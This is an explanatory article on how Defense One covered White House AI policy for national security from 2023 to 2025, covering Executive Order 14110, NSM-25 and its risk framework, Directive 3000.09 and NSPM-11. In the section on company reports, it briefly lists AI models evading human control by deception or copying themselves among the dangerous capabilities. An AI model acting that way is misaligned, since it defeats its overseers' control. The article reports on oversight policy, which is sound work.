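# Defense One's coverage of White House AI policy for national security, 2023–2025

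## Defense One and how the White House sets rules for military AI

Defense One is an American news site about defence and national security, and most of its readers work for the US government. Between 2023 and 2025 it covered three White House documents on artificial intelligence (AI) that affected the Pentagon, the US Department of Defense. President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023 and issued a memorandum for the military and intelligence agencies a year later. President Donald Trump revoked the order when he returned to office in January 2025, and the White House published an AI Action Plan that July. The three documents differ in what they can require people to do. The Pentagon already had its own AI rules before the 2023 order.

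### The site and its owner

Atlantic Media, the company behind *The Atlantic*, launched Defense One in July 2013 with a newsroom of three. Kevin Baron, the first editor, described the intended readers in *Welcome to Defense One* (2013) as national security leaders, professionals in the field and interested citizens. In March 2020 a private equity firm, Growth Catalyst Partners, bought control of the Atlantic Media division that ran the site. The division, now called GovExec, announced the deal in *Growth Catalyst Partners Acquires Significant Stake in Government Executive Media Group* (2020).

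Besides publishing news, Defense One's owner, GovExec, sells data and marketing to companies that want government contracts, and it advertises its reach among officials as a selling point. This is common in the trade press, but it means that GovExec earns money from firms with a stake in what the Pentagon buys.

The readership figures come from the company too. GovExec's *Award-Winning Journalists Tara Copp, Jacqueline Feldscher, Jen Hlad, and Caitlin Kenney* (2021) put the share of Defense One's audience in the executive branch, Congress and the military at 77%. GovExec's *Ten Years of Defense One* (2023) claimed well over a million page views a month. Outside measurement is scarce. In the site's early years, the audience-research firm comScore found its traffic too low to measure, while the site counted 600,000 visitors a month, according to Digiday's *Atlantic Media takes a page from Quartz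 with Defense One*.

Defense One runs news under labels such as "Policy", "Threats" and "Science & Tech", and commentary under "Ideas". Outside contributors write much of the commentary, and the editors ask them to take a side. The site's *Writers' Guidelines* call for 800 to 1,000 words that make a fresh argument and end with recommendations for US defence leaders. Defense One pays freelancers only for original reporting, so opinion contributors write to reach its audience. Some have taken a direct part in the events they write about. Baron recalled that John Allen, a retired general who had commanded the war in Afghanistan, published a piece there urging the destruction of the Islamic State and later handed President Obama a printed copy in the Oval Office. An "Ideas" article is therefore good evidence of what its author wanted the government to do, but weaker evidence of what the site's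 reporters had found.

Among those reporters, Patrick Tucker, the science and technology editor, is the one who repeatedly covers AI. He wrote *The Naked Future* (2014), about prediction from personal data, and was deputy editor of *The Futurist* magazine for nine years. Three weeks before Biden's order, GovExec put Tucker in charge of a quarterly event series on how AI might transform military operations, as part of a wider push into the subject (*Defense One Announces Promotions Across Editorial Team*, 2023).

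Tucker tends to write about what happens when a technology is put into use. In the Nextgov/FCW archive of his work, one article describes how staff cuts set back Advana, a Pentagon data platform that had attracted many users, and another covers the military's interest in language models small enough to run on a laptop. A third argues that the real danger of military AI is worse human judgment rather than killer robots. He covers policy documents mostly through their effect on the people who build, buy or operate the systems.

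### Shared articles

Some of the AI policy coverage on Defense One comes from outside its own newsroom. Its owner, GovExec, also owns Nextgov/FCW, which covers technology across the federal government, including computer systems, procurement, cybersecurity and the agencies that serve the public. Nextgov and FCW were competitors until GovExec bought FCW in 2021. Their editors, Konkel, Mazmanian and Schneider (2023), announced a merger in May 2023 in *Combining FCW and Nextgov*. One of them, Frank Konkel, has been editor-in-chief of all GovExec's titles, including Defense One, since February 2024 (GovExec, 2026).

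A July 2024 story shows how the sharing works. Defense One's *Trump pledges to ax Biden's AI-safety order* (2024) appeared under the "Policy" label, but the phrase "told Nextgov/FCW" shows that two of its sources spoke to another publication. The R Street Institute, the think tank where one of them works, reposted the story with the same passage under a slightly different headline, *Trump pledges to ax Biden's AI executive order*.

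The article's content reflects its origin, covering government benefits, health programmes, biased algorithms and the politics of content moderation. It quotes no one from the Pentagon and does not discuss what repeal would mean for military AI, which a Defense One reader might have expected to be its main subject.

Nextgov/FCW also republishes Tucker's work from Defense One, and reporters from the two newsrooms shared a byline on a 2026 story about Anthropic's Glasswing cybersecurity programme. A shared article still counts as Defense One's coverage because Defense One's editors chose to run it. But if it leaves out the military, that is most likely because its reporter was writing for readers at civilian agencies.

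### What an order, a memorandum and a plan can compel

An executive order is a signed instruction from the president to the executive branch. It needs a legal basis, and the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), Biden's order on AI, opens by citing the Constitution and the laws of the United States. Federal agencies must carry out a lawful order, but a president can place duties on private companies only where Congress has passed a law that allows it.

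The 2023 order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president place requirements on industry for national defence. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, judged that the order most likely drew on Title VII of the act, which includes a power to demand information from businesses. On that basis, the order could require AI developers to report to the government.

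A president can cancel a predecessor's order by issuing a new one. Route Fifty's *Trump axes Biden's AI executive order* (2025) reported that Trump ended Biden's order and nearly 80 other Biden-era actions in a single order. The work agencies have already done under an order is harder to undo. In the July 2024 story, Divyansh Kaushik, a senior fellow at American Policy Ventures, pointed out that agencies would have to go through formal rulemaking to withdraw any final regulation issued under the order. An unnamed source at a technology trade association expected repeal to be largely "inconsequential" because many deadlines had passed and agencies had done the work. The source made an exception for companies' continuing duty to report, which depended on the order staying in force.

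The White House budget office's memos telling agencies how to use and buy AI remained after the earlier order was revoked. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order* noted that Trump's replacement order gave officials sixty days to update the memos, and argued that how much changed in practice would depend on those revisions.

A national security memorandum is also a presidential instruction to agencies, but it deals with defense, intelligence and foreign policy, and part of it may be secret. Biden's October 2024 memorandum on AI set policy and gave many agencies specific tasks, according to CSIS's *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*. It was addressed to the secretaries of defense, state, energy and other departments, and had a classified annex, according to DLA Piper's *White House issues first-ever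 National Security Memorandum on AI*.

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised in 2000 that a presidential directive, whatever its label, has the same legal effect as an executive order, and that both remain in force after a change of president until a later president acts. The 2023 order had called for the 2024 memorandum, but revoking the order did not by itself revoke the memorandum.

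An action plan has no legal force of its own. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) described the contents of Trump's 28-page AI Action Plan as policy recommendations, and Loeb & Loeb's *What To Know About "America's AI Action Plan"* (2025) called them mainly high-level. Breaking Defense's *How the Pentagon plays into Trump's sprawling artificial intelligence 'Action Plan'* counts 19 recommendations that involve the Pentagon, including one for a virtual proving ground.

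An official who ignored a recommendation would not break the law, but a cabinet secretary has good reason to take it seriously because the president can dismiss them. A recommendation becomes binding only through another measure, such as a new order, a budget line, a contract term or a regulation. A later president can stop following a plan without revoking it.

### Why military systems have separate rules

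Federal law treats "national security systems" separately from other government information systems. They handle classified material or serve intelligence work, the command of forces, weapons, or other functions critical to a military or intelligence mission. The definition excludes routine business software, so a Pentagon payroll program generally follows the same rules as one at a civilian department, but a targeting system does not. The budget office writes most of the rules for civilian systems. Defence and intelligence officials write most of those for national security systems, and can fit them to secret work and keep them secret where necessary.

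The split explains why Biden's AI policy came in two parts. The Council on Foreign Relations observed that the 2023 order and the budget office's guidance only partly covered the Pentagon and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). Covington's *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that Section 4.8 of the order left the rest to a later document, the 2024 memorandum, which covered AI in national security systems and for military or intelligence purposes. The trade publication Inside Defense led its report with this deferral on the day Biden signed the order. The order mostly left policy on weapons for later.

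### The Pentagon's rules before October 2023

The Pentagon had not waited for the White House. In February 2020 Mark Esper, then secretary of defense, adopted five ethical principles for AI that an advisory panel, the Defense Innovation Board, had drawn up. They apply to combat and office work alike, as MeriTalk reported. In the Pentagon's wording AI must be:

- responsible: people use appropriate judgment and care, and remain answerable for what the system does;
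- equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to reduce unintended bias;
- traceable: the staff concerned understand the technology and can audit its methods and data;
- reliable: each system has defined uses, and testers check it against those uses throughout its life;
- governable: the system can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people can switch it off if it misbehaves.

In June 2022 the Pentagon published the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, a plan for applying these broad commitments. The 47-page plan has six headings, including governance, the trust of the troops who use the systems, purchasing and workforce, according to FCW's *The Pentagon's plan for 'responsible AI'* (2022). "Responsible AI" became the department's name for the whole approach. But a year later the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found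 that the Pentagon still had no department-wide guidance on how its many branches should acquire AI.

DoD Directive 3000.09, the policy on autonomy in weapons, is older and much more specific. The Pentagon first issued it in November 2012. Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks signed the revised version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), on 25 January 2023. In a Department of Defense news article, an official speaking on background called the revision "a clarification, not a major change".

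The directive classifies weapons by whether an operator chooses the target. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets with no further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A "specific group" means something like one particular formation of enemy tanks, not a model of tank. A missile that an operator sends against that formation is therefore semi-autonomous, whereas a drone that finds and attacks any tank of a given type is autonomous.

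The central rule requires both kinds to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". Human judgment here means involvement in the broader decision about how, when, where and why to use the weapon. A commander who understands a system and sends it into a certain area for a certain time under the laws of war may satisfy the rule without approving each strike. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) makes clear that the rule neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a person to control each shot, although journalists often report that it does one or the other.

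The directive does not specify how much judgment is "appropriate". The US government defended this in a 2018 paper, arguing that the right level varies with the weapon, the type of warfare and even the function within a single system. In its *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023), Human Rights Watch saw the revision as a missed chance to clear up an ambiguity dating from 2012. Both points seem fair. A missile defence system with seconds to react cannot work like a drone looking for people. But without a stated minimum, outsiders have little basis for holding the Pentagon to account.

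The firmer constraint is the review process. Unless an exemption applies, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins. The weapon must pass a second review before the military fields it, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering.

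At the first stage, reviewers check, among other things, that the design allows for human judgment, that the weapon will stay within the time and area its commander intends, and that if it cannot, it will stop the engagement or prompt for new instructions. By the second stage, testers must have shown that the weapon performs under realistic conditions, with an enemy trying to defeat it. Lawyers review the weapon at both stages. A weapon that uses AI must also comply with the 2020 principles and the 2022 strategy.

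The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from the senior review. It also exempts supervised systems that defend bases, crewed vehicles or deployed drones by firing at objects rather than people, such as a ship's guns shooting down incoming missiles. It does not cover cyber weapons or mines at all. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

The directive also applies only to the Pentagon. *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic, pointed out that it does not cover the CIA, which has flown armed drones abroad. Because the directive is an internal policy, Pentagon leaders can rewrite it without a vote in Congress, although a law passed in December 2023 requires them to notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days.

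None of these rules depended on an executive order from Biden, so revoking one would leave them in place. The White House actions that came after them were:

- **30 October 2023:** Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI.
- **24 October 2024:** Biden issues the National Security Memorandum on AI, NSM-25.
- **20 January 2025:** Trump revokes Executive Order 14110.
- **23 January 2025:** Trump signs a replacement, Executive Order 14179, which leads to the AI Action Plan.
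- **23 July 2025:** The White House publishes the AI Action Plan, with more than 90 recommended federal actions.
- **5 June 2026:** Trump issues a national security memorandum on AI, NSPM-11.

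## Biden's October 2023 executive order

Most of the 39-page Executive Order 14110 has little to do with the military and covers subjects such as visas, patents, health care, privacy and the hiring of civil servants. But it required companies to report to the government on their most powerful AI models, gave the Pentagon several tasks with deadlines, and put off the rules for military and intelligence uses. Defense One does not appear to have published an article on the signing. It ran two articles on closely related subjects in November 2023, but neither mentions the order.

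Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. The Congressional Research Service's *The AI Executive Order and Its Potential Implications for DOD* (2023), a note for members of Congress, mistakenly gives the date as 20 October.

### Company reports on powerful models

Section 4.2 gave the secretary of commerce 90 days to require reports from any company that was developing a "dual-use foundation model" or showed an intent to. The order defined this as a general-purpose model, trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The model also had to be good at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify to become good at them. The order's examples were helping non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons, automating the discovery and use of software flaws for cyberattacks, and evading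 human control by deception. A model still met the definition if its developer added safeguards to keep users from these abilities. In annotations to the order, experts at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, cited GPT-4 as the kind of model that had caught policymakers' attention (CNAS (2023)).

Companies had to keep the government informed about:

- any training under way or planned, and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers;
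- who owned and held the model's weights, the trained parameters that anyone with a copy can use to run the model, and how they secured them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately attack a model to find flaws and dangerous abilities, and what the company had done to meet safety objectives.

The tests were supposed to follow guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Until that guidance existed, companies had to hand over the results of any tests they had run on subjects such as biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and a model's ability to copy itself.

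The definition is hard to apply to a model that nobody has tested yet, so the order set a temporary numerical threshold. Until the Commerce Department wrote better criteria, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, where an operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. The threshold measures the total computing work used in training, not the speed of the computers, the size of the model or how dangerous the result is. It is a usable proxy because more computing has generally produced more capable models, but a developer with a more efficient method could build an equally capable model and stay under the threshold. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23.

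A separate rule required anyone who acquired or owned a large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. It applied to clusters in one data centre that had very fast links between machines and could perform 10^20 operations per second. At its theoretical maximum, a cluster of exactly that size would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations and under 17 minutes to pass the biological threshold. Real clusters run below their maximum, so both would take longer.

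The order also directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used in cyberattacks. The order relied on the president's emergency economic powers for this provision and on the Defense Production Act for the reports required from model developers.

The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, criticised the use of the act, arguing that Biden had stretched a law meant for producing, stockpiling and prioritising physical goods to cover gathering information. The act does let the government demand information from companies, so the objection is more about the act's purpose than its wording. The objection is still reasonable, because the order required reports "on an ongoing basis" about software that the government was not necessarily buying.

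The duty was also weaker than some descriptions implied. The order set no minimum score for the tests. The Arms Control Association's *Biden Issues Executive Order on AI Safety* pointed out that the government gained no power to keep a badly flawed model off the market, but suggested that poor results might deter large customers such as the Pentagon from buying it. The Pentagon's buyers would need to see the results for that to happen, and Section 4.2 does not say whether they would.

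President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, according to Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order favors tech innovation while prioritizing security* (2026). Since June 2026, under a new Trump order, officials have asked companies to voluntarily submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release, according to NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Biden's order had required companies to report, but mostly on tests they ran themselves.

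### The Pentagon's tasks

The order's most concrete task was a pilot project in cyber defence. The Pentagon had 180 days, until late April 2024, to plan and complete a trial of AI tools such as large language models (the technology behind ChatGPT) for finding and fixing flaws in critical government software and networks. Its trial was to cover national security systems, and the Department of Homeland Security had to run a parallel one for the rest of the government. Both departments had until late July to report to the president's national security adviser on the flaws they had found and fixed, and what they had learned.

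The secretary of defense also had to:

- sign a contract within 120 days for the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine to study how AI could raise or lower biological risks, including the risks of training models on the government's own data about pathogens;
- report within 180 days on gaps in AI talent, with recommendations on hiring certain noncitizens, giving them access to classified information in defence laboratories, enlisting foreign experts and retaining important staff;
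- advise the Commerce Department on which models and computing clusters should fall under the reporting rules.

Section 4.8 left the military's use of AI in combat to a national security memorandum, and gave White House officials 270 days to submit a draft to the president. The memorandum had to require specific testing and risk-management practices where national security uses of AI might affect the rights or safety of Americans and, "in appropriate contexts", of foreigners. It also had to address how adversaries might use AI. Biden issued it in October 2024 as *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2024).

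The order called for minimum safeguards wherever federal agencies used AI in ways that affected people's rights or safety, including checks for discrimination and a route to human review. Section 10.1(i) exempted national security systems from the resulting guidance. That left the Pentagon's own principles and directives as the main rules for those systems for almost a year.

In October 2024, Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks told a forum on responsible AI that the Pentagon had got ahead in carrying out the order and that its AI was "more resilient and effective than ever", the Department of Defense reported. Hicks was assessing her own department, and published results from the pilot behind her assessment would make it more convincing.

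### How competitors covered the signing

Two of Defense One's competitors immediately analyzed the order for their military readers. DefenseScoop's *Biden tasks Pentagon to carry out new AI pilot for cyber defense* (2023) led with the pilot and noted that it was unclear which part of the Pentagon would run it. Breaking Defense's *White House AI exec order raises questions on future of DoD innovation* (2023) focused more on the effect on contractors. Breaking Defense first based the story on a White House fact sheet, then updated it the next day, after the order's full text came out.

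| Provision | Breaking Defense | DefenseScoop |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber defence pilot | Reported, with an error on the deadline | Reported as the main news |
| Report on AI talent | One sentence | All four subjects |
| Biosecurity study | Reported, without the National Academies | Omitted |
| Memorandum on military and intelligence uses | Reported | Reported in more detail |
| Company reports on powerful models | Reported, with reaction | Only a phrase in a photo caption |
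| Advice to the Commerce Department on who must report | Omitted | Omitted |

The order required the Pentagon to complete the pilot within 180 days, but Breaking Defense reported that it should start by then. The error is small but would matter to anyone planning the work. Neither outlet mentioned the Defense Production Act, the legal basis for the company reports.

Breaking Defense had the better account of what the order might mean for industry, largely because it interviewed Klon Kitchen of Beacon Global Strategies, a consulting firm. Kitchen expected the order to affect purchasing most, since anyone developing AI models and hoping to sell to the Pentagon would have to meet the new standards. That claim goes further than the order's text. The reporting duty applied to developers of very large models whether or not they sold to the Pentagon, and a contractor with a small model for recognising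 vehicles in drone footage, for example, would normally have had nothing to report. Kitchen's prediction that the order's effect would depend on how each department interpreted it was better supported.

The same story quoted Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, who said the new steps would ensure rigorous testing of the most powerful systems before their release. That description is also generous, because the order required companies to disclose test results but did not make release depend on them. Senator Mark Warner, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, said many sections "just scratch the surface" and that the national security provision duplicated some of the work in two recent intelligence laws.

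### Defense One on the Pentagon's data strategy

Three days after the signing, Hicks presented a new Pentagon strategy for data and AI. Defense One's *DOD's new AI and data strategy gives industry a challenge* focused on a demand from Craig Martell, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. He wanted technology companies to stop keeping the data they supply in separate systems that other suppliers and military users cannot search. Martell told reporters that continuing this practice would block the department's plans.

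Those plans depend on what Martell called a "data mesh". Each part of the Pentagon would look after its own data and publish it in a common format that others could find and use, instead of sending it to one central office. The military needs this for Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, its project to connect sensors and commanders across all the services so that, for example, a ship's crew can act on what an air force radar has detected.

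Martell said talks with Palantir, Google, Oracle and Microsoft had gone well, and believed that "everybody's on board". Defense One quoted nobody from those companies. This weakens an article about what companies must give up, because a supplier whose data works only with its own products has a commercial reason to keep it that way.

The strategy itself places much lighter demands on industry than the headline suggests. The Department of Defense's *Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy* (2023) gives most of its instructions to the Pentagon's own branches, which had 60 days to name an office to carry it out. For suppliers, it calls for open technical standards, contracts that avoid dependence on a single vendor, and "appropriate data rights" for the government, which it promises to balance against protecting companies' intellectual property. The challenge to industry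 came mainly from Martell's remarks at the briefing. Defense One was right to report those remarks because they showed readers where the official in charge expected trouble.

The article covers the purpose of this data in less detail. The Department of Defense's *DOD Releases AI Adoption Strategy* (2023) lists five intended results, including "fast, precise and resilient kill chains", the steps from finding a target to striking it. Defense One mentioned faster operations and the lessons of the war in Ukraine, but not kill chains.

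Defense One reported Hicks's view that most commercial generative AI systems, which produce text, images or computer code, were still too immature to meet the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI. The department had nevertheless found more than 180 ways in which such tools might help under supervision, including debugging software, assessing battle damage and summarising documents. Debugging software is close to what Biden had just ordered the Pentagon to test in its cyber pilot, but the article did not mention the order or the deadline it set for that pilot.

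Other outlets connected the Pentagon's AI strategy to the order. Federal News Network's *DoD's new AI strategy focuses on adoption* mentioned the order and the pilot near the top, and MeriTalk's *Pentagon Unveils New AI Adoption Strategy* (2023) described the Pentagon as acting "in step with" the order. But the strategy was not a response to the order. Pentagon reviewers had cleared it for publication on 27 June, four months before Biden signed the order, and officials had planned to release it by the end of the summer, according to DefenseScoop (2023). Defense One's coverage left out some useful context, but it also avoided implying that the order had led to the strategy.

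### "AI has a political problem"

The second article, *AI has a political problem*, reported on a study in the journal *Social Psychological and Personality Science*. The researchers scored how positively or negatively news outlets wrote about AI, including the *Washington Post*, CNN, the *New York Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*. Left-leaning outlets were more hostile to AI than right-leaning ones, which the researchers attributed to greater concern on the left that AI would magnify social biases. They also found that attention to bias after the death of George Floyd in 2020 had affected sentiment towards AI in both liberal and conservative media.

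Defense One suggested that the Pentagon's enthusiasm for AI might be out of step with public trust, and that poor public sentiment could "in theory" hurt recruiting, shrink military budgets and leave the United States further behind China. It advised officials to acknowledge people's social and ethical concerns.

The advice is sensible, but the study offers only limited support for the rest. By Defense One's account, the researchers measured the tone of news articles about AI in general, not what readers believed or what anyone thought about military AI. People also choose outlets that suit their existing views, so a hostile article may reflect its readers' opinions as much as shape them. Defense One partly filled the gap with polls showing growing public worry about AI and wariness among young people about military solutions. But someone who dislikes biased hiring software may not object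 to AI that spots incoming missiles, and the article does not connect either opinion to a decision about enlisting or a vote on the defence budget.

Biden's order would have been a better test of the article's argument about trust. In it, Biden promised not to tolerate AI that disadvantages people "already too often denied equal opportunity and justice", the same concern the researchers had found behind the hostile coverage. But the order exempted national security systems from the anti-discrimination safeguards it required of civilian agencies, and left the rules for the military to a later memorandum.

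## The October 2024 National Security Memorandum

Biden signed NSM-25 on 24 October 2024, a year after the executive order that had called for it. Its aims were to speed up AI adoption by the military and intelligence agencies and to limit what they did with AI. The instructions on adoption are in the memorandum itself, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Most of the limits are in a companion White House document, *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024).

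Defense One does not appear to have published an article on the memorandum. Its closest coverage was a short November 2024 article about a federal task force that tests AI models for national security risks.

### Adopting AI faster

Most recent progress in AI had happened outside government, and the memorandum warned that the United States risked losing ground to its competitors if agencies were slow to use AI. Much of the remedy concerned how agencies buy it. The memorandum gave the Pentagon and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the spy agencies, 30 days to set up a working group on the subject. The group had until late May 2025 to recommend changes to federal purchasing rules that would speed up purchases, let agencies share systems, and help companies with little government contracting experience compete.

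Agencies also had to approve AI for national security systems more quickly and use faster security clearances to recruit technical staff. The Pentagon had to study which allies it could develop AI with. The memorandum made it a national security priority to let skilled foreigners come to work in American AI.

The timing was poor because Trump took office 88 days after Biden signed the memorandum. The purchasing group and a coordinating group of agencies' chief AI officers were due to be set up before then, but almost every other task with a deadline fell to the next administration, including the purchasing recommendations and each agency's rules on AI risk.

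### Protecting and testing companies' models

The memorandum assumed that foreign states "almost certainly" wanted to obtain American advances in AI, whether through research partnerships, investments, insiders or hacking. It particularly emphasized protecting model weights. The committee that reviews foreign investment in American companies had to consider whether a deal would give a foreign buyer access to such secrets. Intelligence officials had 180 days to identify the critical points in the AI supply chain and the most likely ways for foreign actors to disrupt them.

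Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, described threats to American AI development as a top-tier intelligence matter, according to Defense Daily's *New White House Memo Urges Increase Of AI Adoption For National Security*. The memorandum's public text went less far, giving officials 90 days to review the president's intelligence priorities and recommend changes, but its classified annex may have gone further.

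The memorandum relied on the AI Safety Institute for testing. The institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), grew out of the 2023 order and became the government's main contact with companies developing the most advanced models. By late April 2025, it was supposed to test at least two such models before their release, if the companies agreed. It would check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with making biological or chemical weapons, carry out malicious acts on its own, or automate the development of other models with these abilities. The Department of Energy led the work on nuclear risks, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon, had to develop classified tests of hacking ability.

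All of the institute's testing was voluntary. If it found a dangerous ability, it could tell the developer and recommend a remedy, but the memorandum gave it no power to delay a release. Each agency, rather than the institute, had to evaluate the AI it wanted to use for national security. For example, the institute might test whether a commercial chatbot could help someone make a pathogen, while the Pentagon tested its own targeting software.

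### The testing task force

On 20 November 2024 the institute announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) task force to coordinate this testing across the government. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists its first members, who came from the Pentagon, including its AI office and the NSA; the Department of Energy and ten of its laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security; and the National Institutes of Health. They planned to develop new tests and to assess risks together in several fields, including "conventional military capabilities".

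Defense One's *NIST sets up new task force on AI and national security* (2024) named the agencies taking part and most of the task force's fields, but left out conventional military capabilities, the field closest to its readers' work. Its only quotation came from a press release, in which Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo called safe AI innovation a "public safety and national security imperative". The article ended by noting that Trump, who was about to take office, wanted to repeal the 2023 order, which left the institute's future in doubt.

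That doubt was reasonable, but Defense One did not mention that NIST's announcement presented the task force as a way of carrying out the October memorandum. Repealing the 2023 order would therefore have left the task force's stated basis intact. Raimondo's successor, Howard Lutnick, re-established the institute in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The task force also continued, and by May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies, according to NIST.

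### The framework's limits

The framework applied to AI in national security systems, whether new or already in use. It prohibited agencies from using AI to:

- track or target people solely because they exercise constitutional rights such as free speech;
- unlawfully suppress free speech or access to a lawyer;
- unlawfully disadvantage people because of their race, sex, religion or disability, among other characteristics;
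- work out a person's religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation or politics from biometric data alone;
- infer people's emotions without a lawful and justified reason;
- make the final decision on a person's immigration status;
- remove human control from actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

Some of these prohibitions added little to existing law or policy. The ban on unlawful discrimination covered conduct that was already illegal, and Breaking Defense's *How new White House AI memo impacts, and restricts, the Pentagon* (2024) noted that the nuclear rule restated longstanding American policy. Two other prohibitions were conditional. An agency could issue an intelligence report based solely on AI if it warned readers, and it could use AI to estimate civilian casualties if it met certain requirements.

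A second list covered "high-impact" uses, which from late April 2025 agencies could pursue only with extra safeguards. The category included any AI whose output was a principal basis for a decision that could create significant risks to national security, human rights or safety, among other things. Examples included using biometrics alone to identify people in real time for military action, labelling someone a suspected terrorist, and deploying malware that rewrites its own code without human oversight. Similar safeguards, with some additions, applied to AI used to hire, promote or dismiss government staff.

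The framework left AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to Directive 3000.09, so its rules on the use of force mainly affected software that gives commanders information, such as an estimate of how many civilians a strike would kill.

### An example: estimating civilian casualties

The framework's prohibited list includes using AI to estimate civilian casualties from a military strike, but the framework allows this use on two conditions. Testers must rigorously test the software for this defined use, both beforehand and throughout its life. Trained staff who are responsible for such estimates must oversee it, using "appropriate levels of judgment and care". FedScoop, a news site on federal technology, described casualty estimates as prohibited and omitted these conditions. Breaking Defense more accurately called the rule a restriction.

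The software would probably count as high-impact too. Casualty estimates are not among the framework's examples, but the list is not exhaustive, and a commander who relies on a bad estimate may kill people whom a better one would have spared. Before using the software, the Pentagon would have to:

- show that it suits the task better than the alternatives, and that its benefits meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks;
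- check its data, since software trained on images of one country's towns may miscount people in another's;
- test it in realistic conditions and, where practicable, have someone outside the development team evaluate it;
- train its operators to recognise its limits and typical failures, and not to trust its answers too readily;
- make clear who is accountable for decisions based on it, and keep monitoring its performance.

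The Pentagon's chief AI officer could waive a safeguard for up to a year, and then renew the waiver, if the safeguard would be an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer had to justify the decision in writing and report it to the secretary of defense and the White House within three days. This power covered only the safeguards for high-impact uses, so the two conditions on casualty estimates would still apply.

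The framework set no maximum error for an estimate. It also did not specify how long the trained staff should have to check each estimate, although a person can offer much more oversight with an hour to study a target than with thirty seconds. It left limits on civilian deaths from a strike to the existing laws of war.

### Reactions to the memorandum

Sullivan argued that safeguards like these would speed up adoption because "uncertainty breeds caution", according to GZERO Media's *Can the US defense industry harness AI power while mitigating risks?* (2024). Officials have good reason to avoid a tool if they do not know whether it is reliable or whether they are allowed to use it. Michael Horowitz, who had recently left a Pentagon post working on AI, told Breaking Defense that the memorandum struck a good balance between clear prohibitions and rapid adoption. His assessment was not independent,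 since he had helped write Biden-era policy on the subject.

The argument is most convincing for new tools that no one has ruled on yet. It is less convincing for a unit that already has a useful system and must now complete an assessment, find an independent reviewer and retrain its operators before it can continue using it.

Civil liberties groups had the opposite worry, that agencies would assess their own conduct. Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union told FedScoop that security agencies "must not be left to police themselves".

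The framework largely left agencies to oversee their own use of AI. Each agency decided which of its uses were high-impact. Its chief AI officer was responsible for both promoting AI and managing its risks, and was the only official who could grant waivers. The same officer could also carry out the independent evaluation of a system, as long as they had not been directly involved in developing it. There were some outside checks. Agencies had to send the White House an annual list of their high-impact uses, and the Pentagon had to publish the number of waivers each year, though the public could not learn from that number which safeguards officials had waived or for which uses.

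Others doubted that agencies had the staff. In Roll Call's *Biden's AI national security memo calls for heavy lift* (2024), Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security compared the work to assembling a plane while flying it. Agencies would have to hire experts and get them security clearances quickly, while private companies were pouring money and talent into the same technology. The Pentagon was probably better prepared than most agencies. DefenseScoop reported that the technologists behind the Pentagon's first Responsible AI toolkits would help with early work on the memorandum.

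### Trump's replacement, NSPM-11

NSM-25 formally remained in force for another sixteen months after Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025. On 5 June 2026 Trump signed a new memorandum, NSPM-11. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026), published by Defense One's owner, GovExec, described it as an attempt to speed up the use of advanced AI and protect the technology from foreign theft and manipulation.

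The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) revoked NSM-25 in full. Section 3(f) "rescinds and replaces National Security Memorandum-25 and associated guidance". The section does not name the framework, but the framework is almost certainly part of that guidance, since officials wrote it to carry out NSM-25. Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* described the new memorandum more narrowly, as revoking guardrails that the administration considered too restrictive, which could suggest that the rest of NSM-25 survived.

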